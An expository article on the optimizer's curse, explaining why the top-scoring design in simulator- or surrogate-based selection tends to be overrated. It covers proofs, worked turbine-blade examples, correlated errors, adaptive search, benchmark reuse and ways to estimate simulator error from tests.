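# The optimizer's curse in choosing designs by simulated performance

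## Why the best simulated score is usually too high

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the best-scoring option in a set to have a score above its true value, because it was chosen for that score. The name comes from decision analysis, the study of how to compare options whose value is uncertain. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who take value estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect to be disappointed on average, even when the estimates are unbiased. The effect can appear wherever people rank options by imperfect estimates. Engineering design by computer simulation is vulnerable to it because a simulator can easily score thousands of designs that would be too expensive to build.

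*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sets up a search for aircraft wings with a high ratio of lift to drag, where 38 numbers describe each wing. A surrogate, meaning a fast learned model that predicts what a slower simulator or a test would report, estimates that ratio in about a second. The slower simulator solves the equations of airflow and needs around 30 processor-core hours per wing. One search may use up to 4,096 surrogate predictions but only 32 runs of the slow simulator, so it relies mainly on the surrogate to screen wings. The surrogate often predicts strong scores for wings on which the slow simulator fails to return any result.

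*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) reports a similar result for power modules, the switching units of high-power electronics. The designers used a surrogate to search for designs with low stress in a ceramic layer. Its predictions were most optimistic for the designs with the lowest predicted stress, underestimating their stress by about a quarter in the first round.

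A candidate design is one that a team scores and could choose. Its score is the performance the simulator predicts, and its true performance is what it would achieve if the team built it and used it as intended. Higher values are better throughout, so measures like stress, where lower is better, need their sign flipped. Simulator error is score minus true performance, so a positive error means the simulator overrates the design. The chosen design's error is the overstatement, and decision analysts call its average the expected disappointment. Regret is the true performance of the candidate that would truly perform best minus that of the chosen design.

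### Three equal options

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's first example, in which three options each have a true value of exactly 0. An analyst scores each option with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then takes the highest score. That score averages 0.85, all of which is overstatement because every option is worth 0.

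Suppose three equally good pumps are simulated, and the errors in their efficiency scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The highest score is too low only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. In the other seven cases, the highest score has a positive error. Across all eight cases, the highest score is 3.4 points too high on average. This bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors, and it also grows with the number of candidates, though each additional candidate adds less.

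### The general result

Equal options are a special case, but the curse does not depend on them. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that needs neither normal errors nor independent ones. Call the chosen design c and the truly best design b, and write s for score and t for true performance. Then

s(c) − t(c) ≥ s(c) − t(b) ≥ s(b) − t(b).

The left inequality holds because no design is truly better than b, and the right one because no design scored higher than c. The right-hand end is the error in the score of b, which was fixed before anyone saw a score, so by assumption this error averages zero. The left-hand end is the overstatement, so its average cannot be negative, and that average is positive whenever some other design has a real chance of outscoring b.

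If the errors are independent and the scores of all the other designs are held fixed, a design wins only if its own error is above some threshold. An error that averages zero over all cases averages more than zero over the cases where it exceeds a threshold, so the chosen design tends to have a high error.

People with statistical training sometimes find this hard to reconcile with unbiased scores. Smith and Winkler explain it by what the decision maker knows, in a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The scores are unbiased given the true values, meaning that if the team scored one design many times with fresh errors, the average would approach its true value. But when the team chooses a design, it knows the scores and not the true values. Among all the designs that have won with a score of, say, 90, the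 average true performance can be well below 90 even though the scores are unbiased in this sense.

The proof requires the simulator's error to average zero for each design, whatever its true performance. Averaging zero over the whole set of candidates is a slightly weaker condition. A simulator that overrates poor designs and underrates good ones can meet it and still give its winner an accurate score, or even one that is too low. I would not assume that a simulator behaves this way without evidence, and most simulators come with none.

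### Random error and model error

Simulator error has a random part, which changes each time the team runs the simulation, and a model part, which stays the same. A factory simulation, for example, draws random arrival times for orders, so two runs give different results. It also assumes a pattern of arrivals that the team estimated from limited records. *Data-driven Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (2017) shows that more runs reduce the random error, but only more real-world data reduce the model error. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) considers how to divide a budget between collecting data and running simulations.

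Besides wrong inputs, model error can come from missing physics or a coarse mesh, the grid on which a simulator solves its equations. In the power-module study, changing the mesh changed the computed ceramic stress by −15.9% to +15.1% at some designs. A surrogate adds its own errors, usually the same ones at every query.

For a particular wing, the model part of the error is a fixed number, so its average in the proof has to be taken over what the team does not know, which is what flaws its simulator has and which designs' scores they raise. Selecting the best score favors designs whose scores are raised by this part, exactly as it favors designs whose scores are raised by random noise.

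Suppose the three equal options have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 and independent model errors with a standard deviation of 0.8. The combined standard deviation is 1, so the winner's score still averages 0.85. Each kind of error contributes in proportion to its variance, 0.36 for random error and 0.64 for model error, so about 0.31 of the overstatement comes from luck in the run and about 0.54 from the model. If the team re-runs the winner many times and averages the new results, the part due to luck disappears, but the result is still about 0.54 too high on average.

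Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found a case of this outside engineering, in the assignment of refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They built an artificial version of the problem in which no assignment rule could do better than chance, then evaluated an optimized rule with a predictive model, as researchers in the field commonly do. The model predicted gains of around 60%. A popular safeguard is to train one model to choose the rule and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues show that this protects against noise in the data but can fail when the models are biased, even if they look accurate on held-out data. All but two of the 55 papers they collected from the journal *Management Science* relied on evaluation by a model.

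Selection inflates the best score only when errors differ from one design to the next. An error shared by every candidate moves all the scores together and leaves the ranking unchanged. A wrong air density in a wing simulator may be largely a shared error. Smith and Winkler illustrate the difference with two equally good options, each scored too high or too low by a fixed amount with equal chance. When the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option looks too good on average. When the errors always agree, the chosen score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero.

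### A wrong number and a wrong choice

People often confuse reporting too high a score with choosing the wrong design, but the two problems call for different responses. According to Gelman (2026) in *The optimizer's curse*, the curse concerns the score. The optimizer need not be making bad decisions, but a naive estimate of the result will be too optimistic.

The overstatement equals the regret, plus the margin by which the chosen design outscored the truly best one, plus the error in the best design's own score. If scores are unbiased, that last term averages zero, so average overstatement equals average regret plus average margin. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives an equivalent identity for experiments that compare several treatments. Because the margin is never negative, average regret can't exceed average overstatement. It can be far smaller. Among three equal options,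 for example, regret is zero but the average overstatement is still 0.85.

To show how both quantities change with Δ, let the three true values be −Δ, 0 and Δ, with errors of standard deviation 1 as before. The chances and overstatements below come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, and the regrets are calculated directly from the same set-up.

| Gap between neighbours (Δ) | Chance of picking the best | Average overstatement | Average regret |
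|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

With no gap, 0.33 is just the chance of picking one particular design out of three equal ones. Overstatement falls steadily as the designs become easier to tell apart. Regret rises and then falls, because a wrong choice loses little when the differences are tiny and is unlikely when they are large. An error in the 2006 article's original calculation made its overstatements too small wherever there was a gap. At a gap of 1.0, the article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

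When all the scores are equally reliable and the designs are otherwise comparable, the top-scoring design is still the best choice. A sensible correction moves every score towards the average by the same proportion, which doesn't change the ranking. The team should still build that design but promise lower performance than the simulation predicted.

When some estimates are less reliable than others, picking the highest can lead to the wrong choice as well as an inflated score. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The commenter generated the nine labels at random, and the highest came out at 60. Anyone who takes that box gets 45 coins, so the overstatement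 is 15 and the regret, compared with taking the exact box, is 5. A design team is in the same position when it compares a conventional design that its simulator predicts well with a batch of unusual ones that the simulator predicts badly.

In practice, overestimating the chosen design and passing over a better one tend to occur together. Kuraś, Michalski and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Design Thinking Work?*, simulated teams that build prototypes, run noisy tests on them and keep a favourite. The teams overestimated their chosen concept by 4–8%. They also often passed over a better prototype they had already built, which hurt their results about as much as failing to find better ones.

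### Optimism, manipulation and auctions

The optimizer's curse is different from wishful estimating, which is often blamed when a project falls short of its forecast. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive explains the difference with archery. Misaligned sights send every arrow to one side, which is bias, while an unsteady hand scatters arrows around the bullseye, which is imprecision. Wishful estimating is a bias, whereas the curse requires only imprecision and a habit of reporting the most favourable score. A team could tell them apart by building a few candidates picked at random. Wishful estimating would make those candidates' scores too high as well, while the curse would leave them right on average. The winner's score can be too high even when estimates are generally pessimistic. If the scores of the three equal options were all 0.5 too low on average, the winner's would still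 be 0.35 too high.

The best score can be inflated even if nobody cheats. An engineer who adjusts inputs until a favoured design comes out on top will certainly produce an inflated score. But when engineers say that an optimizer "exploits" the errors of a surrogate, they mean the result, not an intent, since the program only compares numbers and keeps the larger one. The three-option example doesn't even involve a search, only three estimates made in good faith and a rule for choosing between them.

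The optimizer's curse most closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers argued that oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases because the firm that wins an auction tends to be the one that most overestimated the oil. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) defines the curse as bidders' systematic failure to allow for this tendency. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes a winner who pays more than the prize is worth from one who finds it worth less than estimated but may still profit. The second, milder version corresponds to choosing a design whose simulated score overstates its performance.

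The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse in auctions both come from selecting the highest estimate, but they arise in different situations. In an auction, many bidders each estimate the value of one object, whereas a design team uses one simulator to score many designs. The auction winner pays a price that rises with the bid and has to consider how rivals will bid. A design team has no such rivals, and its only loss may be that the design performs worse than expected. Thaler notes that fully rational bidders would escape the winner's curse by bidding less, but a design team that fully understands the optimizer's curse can only discount its top raw score, which will still be too high on average. The terms are not always kept separate, since Berman and colleagues, like Bastani and colleagues, use "winner's curse" for cases without an auction.

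## Estimating how large the overstatement will be

Three equally good options with independent normal errors gave an average overstatement of 0.85 standard deviations. Real candidates usually differ in quality, and there are usually many more than three. If true performance and simulator error are both roughly normal, a short formula covers this wider case.

### The formula for normal values and errors

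Suppose a team scores n designs whose true performances come from a normal distribution with standard deviation t. Each simulated score is the design's true performance plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²).

Write k(n) for the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top score then averages k(n)·√(t² + s²) above the mean of all designs. Part of this lead is real and the rest is error. For normal quantities it divides, on average, in proportion to the two variances. A share t²/(t² + s²), which is the reliability of the scores, comes from real quality, and the remaining s²/(t² + s²) comes from error. Multiplying the lead by each share gives

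average real gain = k(n) · t² / √(t² + s²)

average overstatement = k(n) · s² / √(t² + s²)

where the real gain is the chosen design's true performance minus that of an average design. If all the designs are equally good, t is 0 and the overstatement is k(n)·s.

There is no simple exact expression for k(n). Ben-Haim writes it as an integral, using the fact that the largest of n draws is below v only if all n are. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it up to n = 200 and compares several shortcuts. One shortcut, the 0.5264^(1/n) quantile of the standard normal distribution, fits in a spreadsheet cell and is typically about 0.02 too low. The better-known √(2 ln n) is only an upper limit, and a poor one for short lists. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the correct value is 1.03.

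Suppose a team is choosing a turbine blade by a performance index. Across the designs it might consider, true performance has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of t = 5. The simulator's errors have a standard deviation of s = 5. The scores then have a standard deviation of 7.07 and a reliability of one half.

| Blades scored | k(n) | Average top score | Average true performance of that blade | Average overstatement | Average regret |
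|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 106.0 | 103.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 110.9 | 105.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 117.7 | 108.9 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 127.2 | 113.6 | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 134.4 | 117.2 | 17.2 | 7.1 |

(Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.) More search still helps in this example, since going from 10 blades to 10,000 improves the chosen blade by about 8 points. But its score rises by about 16, so the overstatement grows too. Regret also grows, because the truly best blade in a large batch is very good and another blade often scores higher in the simulator. The returns diminish quickly, as adding 90 blades to a batch of 10 raises k(n) almost as much as adding 990,000 to a batch of 10,000.

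These figures are averages over many such choices. If the best of 100 blades scores 117.7, its true performance averages 108.9, with a standard deviation of ts/√(t² + s²), or 3.5 points. The chance that its true performance is at least as high as its score is less than 1%.

The steady benefit from more search depends on the normal assumption. It can fail when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

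### More candidates or a better simulator

Suppose the team keeps its 100 blades but halves the simulator's error, to s = 2.5. The chosen blade is now worth 111.2 on average instead of 108.9, and its score averages 114.0, which is 2.8 too high. With the old simulator, the team would need about 800 blades to do as well, and the chosen blade's score would average about 122.4, which is 11.2 too high.

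If the error doubles to s = 10, the highest-scoring of 100 blades scores 128.0 on average, but its true performance averages only 105.6. A less accurate simulator therefore produces a higher winning score but a poorer blade, so a team that compared simulators by their winning scores would prefer the least accurate one.

A better simulator removes a larger fraction of the overstatement when its errors are small compared with the real differences between designs. The overstatement is then close to k(n)·s²/t, and halving the error removes about three quarters of it. When the errors are much larger than the differences, the overstatement is close to k(n)·s, and halving the error removes only half.

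A more varied set of candidates also reduces the overstatement. With s = 5 and t = 10, the best of 100 blades is 22.4 points better than the average design, and its overstatement falls from 8.9 to 5.6 points.

### Short lists of known options

The formula averages over all the sets of designs the team might have drawn. Smith and Winkler's example with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ keeps the set fixed, so it is a useful check. The table compares the formula's results with their original and corrected figures for expected disappointment, using s = 1 and t = Δ, the sample standard deviation of the three values.

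| Gap between neighbours (Δ) | Published in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The 2006 figures that Smith and Winkler later corrected closely match a different quantity, the average amount by which the top score exceeds the true value of the best option, which leaves out the regret. At a gap of 1.0, the regret is 0.32, exactly the difference between 0.54 and 0.22. Berman and colleagues treat bias against the best option, bias for the chosen option and regret as separate targets, because the right correction depends on which one matters to the decision maker. The bias for the chosen option is the one that matters to a team that has to promise a level of performance.

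The formula is close when the gaps between designs are small and too high when they are large. It treats the true values as random draws, which are sometimes nearly tied, and errors decide the winner in near-ties. Designs spaced evenly and far apart have no near-ties, so errors affect the choice less. For a handful of designs that clearly differ, the team can get a better estimate by running a small simulation. Each run assumes plausible true values, adds random errors, picks the top score and records how far that score is above the truth. The team repeats this a few thousand times.

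A team that does not trust the normal assumption can still bound the average overstatement. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved limits that hold for unbiased errors with any distribution. If the errors are independent and all have standard deviation s, the largest of n errors averages at most s·√((n − 1)/2). The chosen design's error can't be larger than the largest error, so the same limit applies to the average overstatement. The limit is 1.00·s for three candidates and 2.12·s for ten, not far above the 0.85·s and 1.54·s expected with normal errors. For 100 candidates, the limit is too loose to be much use, at 7.04·s compared with 2.51·s for normal errors.

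In some of their experiments, the normal model also predicted too large an overstatement. In three groups of eight classifiers, every classifier was more than 95% accurate, and each was scored on its own eight test items. The normal model predicted that the top score would exceed the best true accuracy by between 7.6 and 7.9 points. The actual excess was between 2.1 and 2.4 points, because no score can exceed 100%. The same could happen with an efficiency close to its physical limit, provided the simulator never reports a value above that limit.

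### Errors that all candidates share

Because an error common to every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged, only the errors that differ between designs belong in s.

Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, give an exact rule for normal errors that are all equally correlated. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, selection produces the same bias as it would with independent errors of variance (1 − ρ)s², whatever the designs' true values are.

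If the blade simulator's errors have s = 5 and a correlation of 0.75 between blades, the part of the error that differs between blades has a variance of 6.25, which corresponds to s = 2.5. The best-scoring of 100 blades is therefore overstated by 2.8 points on average, compared with 8.9 if the errors were independent, and the team chooses as well as it would with independent errors half as large. The shared part of the error, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, still makes the chosen blade's reported score uncertain. If the simulator also overrates all blades on average, that full amount is added to the overstatement.

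Hu and Tang study AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score better, and they derive a version for comparisons with an existing design. The system scores each candidate and the current version on the same test questions. The measured improvement of candidate i is its true improvement, plus an error c that is the same for all candidates, plus an error of its own. If the candidates' own errors have standard deviation d, then

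average overstatement = k(n) · d² / √(t² + d²) + average of c

and the chosen candidate's real lead over the average candidate is k(n) · t² / √(t² + d²). These are the earlier formulas with d in place of s and one extra term. The shared error arises because every candidate faces the same questions and the same rival. With fresh questions, it averages zero. But if the current version earlier won on these very questions, its own score is probably inflated, and every new candidate's measured improvement is then too small by that amount. A blade team has the same problem when it compares new blades with a current favourite that it picked using the same simulator.

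The formula also assumes that the team reports the winner's score whatever it is. Teams often go ahead with a new design only if it appears to beat the current one, which adds a second selection. Hu and Tang give the example of a single candidate that is truly worse than the current design by one standard deviation of the error. Its error averages zero over all trials, but 1.53 standard deviations over the trials in which it appears better.

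Because shared errors cancel, scoring every candidate under the same conditions can be very effective. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of one language model on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, with a budget of 64 questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's accuracy was overstated by about 3.5 percentage points. When each answered eight questions of its own, the overstatement was about 21.4 points. (Their own figures of 3.09 and 18.87 measure the excess over the best configuration, so the regret has to be added.)

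Much of the improvement comes from asking each configuration more questions. With separate questions, the largest of the eight errors averaged 24.1 points. Asking each configuration eight times as many questions should divide that by √8, to about 8.5. With shared questions the average was 5.2, and the further drop comes from cancellation, since a hard set of questions lowers every configuration's score. For blades, the equivalent of sharing questions is to simulate every design with the same sequence of random gusts.

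### Similar designs

A set of similar candidates behaves like a smaller set of independent ones. Suppose the 100 blades are ten families of ten near-copies, and the blades in each family have almost the same true performance and the same simulator error. The team effectively has only ten distinct scores, so the row for 10 blades in the turbine table applies. The winner's true performance is 105.4 rather than 108.9, and its overstatement is 5.4 rather than 8.9.

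Designs usually resemble each other only partly. If the true values of any two designs have correlation a, and their errors have correlation b, the formulas still work with t² replaced by (1 − a)t² and s² by (1 − b)s². With a = b = 0.75, the best of 100 blades has a real gain of 4.4 points and an overstatement of 4.4 points, about the same as choosing the best of six independent blades.

The designs' true values can be more or less strongly correlated than their simulation errors. If a team makes 100 tiny variations on one blade and scores each with a noisy simulation, the true values are almost identical but the errors are independent. The top score is then about 12.5 points too high, and choosing that blade gains almost nothing. If a simulator instead makes nearly the same error on every blade in a family whose real performance varies, it will rank that family well.

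*Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) examines how knowing that a design won changes the estimate of its true value when both true values and errors are correlated across designs. If the errors are less correlated than the true values, the estimate should be lower than one based on the design's score alone, and if they are more correlated, it should be higher. If the two correlations are equal, the estimate does not change.

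### Searches that use earlier scores

So far the team has chosen its candidates before seeing any scores. Many design searches instead use earlier scores to propose new candidates, and the number of candidates can then be a very poor measure of search strength.

Suppose that 100 yes-or-no choices define a blade. In each choice, one option truly adds 0.5 points to the index and the other subtracts 0.5. The simulator's error adds another 0.5 points to one option and subtracts 0.5 from the other, and it is the same in every run. The error raises the score of the better option in 50 of the choices and the worse option in the other 50. Blades made by choosing at random have a mean of 100 and t = s = 5, as before, so the best of 100 random blades scores about 117.7.

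Now the team starts from one random blade and changes each choice in turn, keeping a change only if the score rises. This takes 101 simulator runs. In the 50 choices where the simulator's error and the true effect favor the same option, the team finds the option that adds a full point to the score. In the other 50, the two effects cancel, so changing the choice doesn't affect the score and the team leaves it as it was. The final blade scores 150 on average and is worth 125.

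This blade is much better than the best of 100 random ones, but its overstatement is 25 points, compared with the 8.9 that the formula gives for about 100 candidates. Random search could hardly get this far, since even for ten billion candidates k(n) is about 6.45, which would put the top score at 145.6. The step-by-step search succeeds because each run gives a clue about one choice, and the final blade combines all the clues, including the false ones. Only the model part of simulator error can build up in this way, because a lucky run for one blade does not carry over to the next.

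Hu and Tang found a milder form of this in a program that repeatedly rewrites instructions for a language model. Where the program's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what their formula predicted from the number of candidates in the pool.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, offer a measure of search strength that covers both kinds of search. They prove that the average overstatement is at most s·√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, with true values held fixed. This quantity measures how strongly the choice depends on the errors. For the best of n equally good designs with independent errors, I equals ln n, so e^I can serve as an equivalent number of candidates. Real differences between designs reduce I, because a clearly superior design is chosen whatever the errors are.

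In the example with 100 choices, the value of I is about 21.6 if the simulator's error on each choice is equally likely to favour either option. The limit on the overstatement is then 33 points, compared with the actual 25, and the equivalent number of candidates is over two billion. A team can rarely calculate I for a real search, but it explains why only 101 runs can produce such a large overstatement.

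Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem in the reuse of test sets. A test set is a limited sample, so some models score better on it by chance, and testing them on it again repeats the error, much as rerunning a simulator repeats its model error. According to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017), if developers choose n models in advance and test them on m examples, the error is at most of the order of √(ln n / m), but it can be far larger if they use each result to design the next model. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes an attack for yes-or-no predictions that produces an error of the order of √(n/m) by combining many predictors that each did slightly better than chance on the test set. For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the two formulas give about 3 and 32 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

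The number of rounds matters as well as the number of candidates. *The Ladder* (2015) cites a method of answering test-set queries whose error grows as √(r · ln n / m), where r is the number of times the developer adapts to earlier results. By analogy, proposing 1,000 blades in two batches should give a search less opportunity to exploit the simulator's flaws than proposing them one at a time.

The amount of detail in each result also affects the size of the overstatement. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks by using the released results to build an entry that would look better than it was. When the attacker saw only new records for the overall score, its entry came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the attacker saw the separate task scores of every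 entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks. A blade search that uses separate scores for efficiency, stress and vibration may likewise overstate performance more than one that uses a single index.

These attacks are deliberate worst cases. Allouah and Duchi also cite an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting from ordinary use. A search among near-copies of one blade may also overstate performance by less than expected from the number of designs tried, so that number does not give a reliable lower or upper bound on the overstatement.

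A team can estimate the overstatement in advance by running its search on an artificial problem. It treats its simulator's output as the true performance, adds an invented error that varies across designs about as much as it believes the real error does, and runs the complete search on the sum. The overstatement is the invented error in the winning design's score, which the team knows exactly. Repeating the process with other invented errors gives an average.

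## Measuring the simulator's error from tests and past projects

The formulas for the overstatement require the spread of the simulator's error and the spread of true performance across the candidates. Few teams know either, but they can estimate both from designs they have simulated, built and tested.

### Testing a random sample

The team draws designs at random from its candidates, builds and tests them, and subtracts each test result from the design's simulated score. The average of these differences estimates the simulator's average error. Their variance estimates the variance of the simulator's error plus the variance of the test's measurement noise, which the team can estimate by testing a few designs more than once. The variance of the test results minus the noise variance estimates how much true performance varies. The team also checks how well the designs' ranking by score agrees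 with their ranking by test result.

Suppose the turbine team tests 20 of its blades, and repeated tests of one blade vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If true performance and simulator error both have a standard deviation of 5, as before, the test results have a variance of about 29, and so do the differences between simulated and tested performance. Subtracting the test noise's variance of 4 leaves 25 in each case, so the team recovers the standard deviation of 5 for both true performance and simulator error.

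A small sample of blades gives only a rough estimate of the spread of the simulator's error, even if the tests are noise-free. An estimate of 5 has a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 7.3 if it comes from 20 blades, and 3.4 to 9.1 if it comes from ten.

The team can also plot test results against scores and fit a straight line. The slope is the average increase in true performance for each extra point of score. For these blades it is 0.5, the same as the reliability. The top score of 100 blades averages 17.7 points above the mean, so if the simulator is right on average, the overstatement is 17.7 × (1 − slope), or 8.9 points. With 20 tests, the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.78, which puts the overstatement between about 4 and 14 points. This method works even if the simulator systematically underrates good designs, provided the relationship remains linear up to the scores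 the search reaches.

A small random sample contains few of the designs that a search would choose. The team can include more of them by dividing the candidates into bands by score and sampling at random within each band, with more draws from the top one. To estimate the simulator's average error, it must then weight each band by its share of all the candidates. An unweighted average would make the simulator look too optimistic, because blades that score 110 are overrated by 5 points on average even though the simulator is unbiased over all blades. Bands by type of design also help if the simulator may be less accurate for unusual types.

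### Winners of earlier searches

Most teams already have some pairs of scores and results, because they tested the designs that won earlier searches. Suppose a team's simulator has an error that averages zero over all blades, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the team has run ten searches of 100 blades each. The winners' scores would be about 8.9 points too high on average, and their errors would have a standard deviation of 3.8. If the team took these blades as typical, it would conclude that its simulator overrates every blade by about nine points, and it would underestimate how much the error varies.

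Past winners are the right sample, though, for predicting how the next winner will perform. If the next search again scores 100 blades of the same kind, the team can subtract 8.9 from the top score to get a forecast that is right on average, without any theory about normal distributions. The same correction does not apply to a stronger search. With 10,000 blades the overstatement would be 13.6 points, and it could be far larger in a search that builds on earlier scores.

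Scoring designs that the team built before it had the simulator is another way to get pairs of simulated and measured performance with little extra work. The team chose these designs without the simulator, so its errors did not affect which ones were built. However, they are often more conventional than the current candidates, and if the developers tuned the simulator to match them, its errors on them will be unusually small.

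### Re-runs and split data

Running the simulator several times on one design, with different random seeds (the numbers that fix its random draws), measures the random part of the error and costs much less than building anything. If a blade's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the random part accounts for 9 of the total error variance of 25, and the model part for the other 16. Re-running the highest-scoring of 100 blades many times and averaging the results would then lower its score by about 3.2 points on average and leave it 5.7 points too high.

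The team could instead average many runs of every blade before choosing. It would then pick a slightly better blade, worth 109.8 rather than 108.9, but that blade's score would still be 6.3 points too high.

If the winning design scores lower when the team simulates it again, luck probably contributed to the win. If the score stays the same, the team learns only that there was little random error, because a simulator with no random element gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong.

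Splitting the data between a model that chooses the design and another that scores it has the same limit. It removes errors due to chance, but not errors from the form of the model or from something missing in all the data.

### An accurate model that promises a false gain

Bastani and colleagues constructed a simple case in which a model passes the usual checks but predicts a gain that does not exist. A setting x ranges from 0 to 1. As x increases, the true outcome rises linearly from 0 to a peak, then falls linearly back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose the peak is 100, at x = 0.99. An analyst has unlimited, noise-free data from settings drawn uniformly at random, and fits a straight line through the origin.

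The best-fitting line is 99.5x. Its typical error is 5.8 points and it explains 96% of the variance in outcomes. But the line is highest at x = 1, so the optimizer picks that setting, where the model predicts 99.5 and the true outcome is 0. A setting picked at random would have averaged 50, so the optimizer's choice is 50 points worse than a random one, though the model predicted it would be about 50 points better.

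Splitting the data makes no difference here, because each half of an unlimited data set produces the same line, so the second model makes the same predictions as the first. The predictions also look well calibrated, meaning that among cases with similar predictions, the average outcome is close to the prediction. This fails for the top 1% of predictions, which average 99 while the outcomes average 50.

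Twenty tests at random settings would all miss the faulty 1% about 82% of the time. A single test of the chosen setting would expose the fault, which is a good reason to test leading designs as well as random ones.

A straight line is obviously the wrong shape for a curve with a peak, so Bastani and colleagues added an example in which the model has the right form. Refugees go to one of two cities, A or B, and their prospects depend on a personal characteristic, not on the city. Nearly everyone in the data went to B, so the data barely show whether the characteristic matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect equally between the two explanations.

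The fitted model predicts well for people placed as they were in the past, but it implies that people with low values of the characteristic would do better in A. If the characteristic has a standard normal distribution and each unit of it is worth b, the model predicts an average gain of about 0.2b from following it, but the real gain is zero. Fresh data lead to the same division because it is caused by the penalty, not by chance. A blade team could have this problem if thickness and stiffness rose together in every blade it had tested. Its surrogate could not separate their effects, and a search might soon propose blades with one but not the other.

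In their larger refugee simulation, where no assignment could beat chance, they also refitted the models to resampled data. This removed most of the false gain for random forests and some of it for boosted trees, but none for a penalized regression. An unbiased method counts only the refugees whose actual city matched the recommended one, but with 43 cities, few did, and the results were too noisy to contradict the false gain. The simulation shows that model-based evaluation is unreliable, not that refugee matching fails in practice. After seeing the critique, the researchers who proposed one of the matching methods produced model-free estimates of its gains.

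Of the 53 papers in the survey that relied on a model, 25 defended the model by citing its predictive accuracy, and 35 used the same model to choose a policy and to evaluate it.

### Robots in simulation and in reality

Robotics is now a good source of paired tests because researchers want to compare control policies without running thousands of physical trials. These policies are usually neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A policy's score is its success rate in simulation, and its success rate on a real robot estimates its true performance.

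These studies report up to three measures of agreement. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation, ρ, does the same for their ranks. Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the researchers find the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. They then average these differences over all the policies. An MMRV of 0.03 means an average of 3 percentage points, and zero means the simulator never reversed a pair.

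*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators (SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM) with the same real robot on nine tabletop tasks, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that builds a simulated scene from a single video. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) also rebuilds a workspace from video, mainly to generate training data, and checks it on a task with one object and a task with two.

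| Simulator | Policies compared | r | ρ | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 5 | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 5 | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 5 | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| REALM, policies fine-tuned in it | 5 | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.015 |
| SimFoundry | 3 or 5, depending on the task | 0.911 | – | 0.018 |
| DREAM, one object | 3 | 0.98 | – | 0.000 |
| DREAM, two objects | 3 | 0.99 | – | 0.000 |

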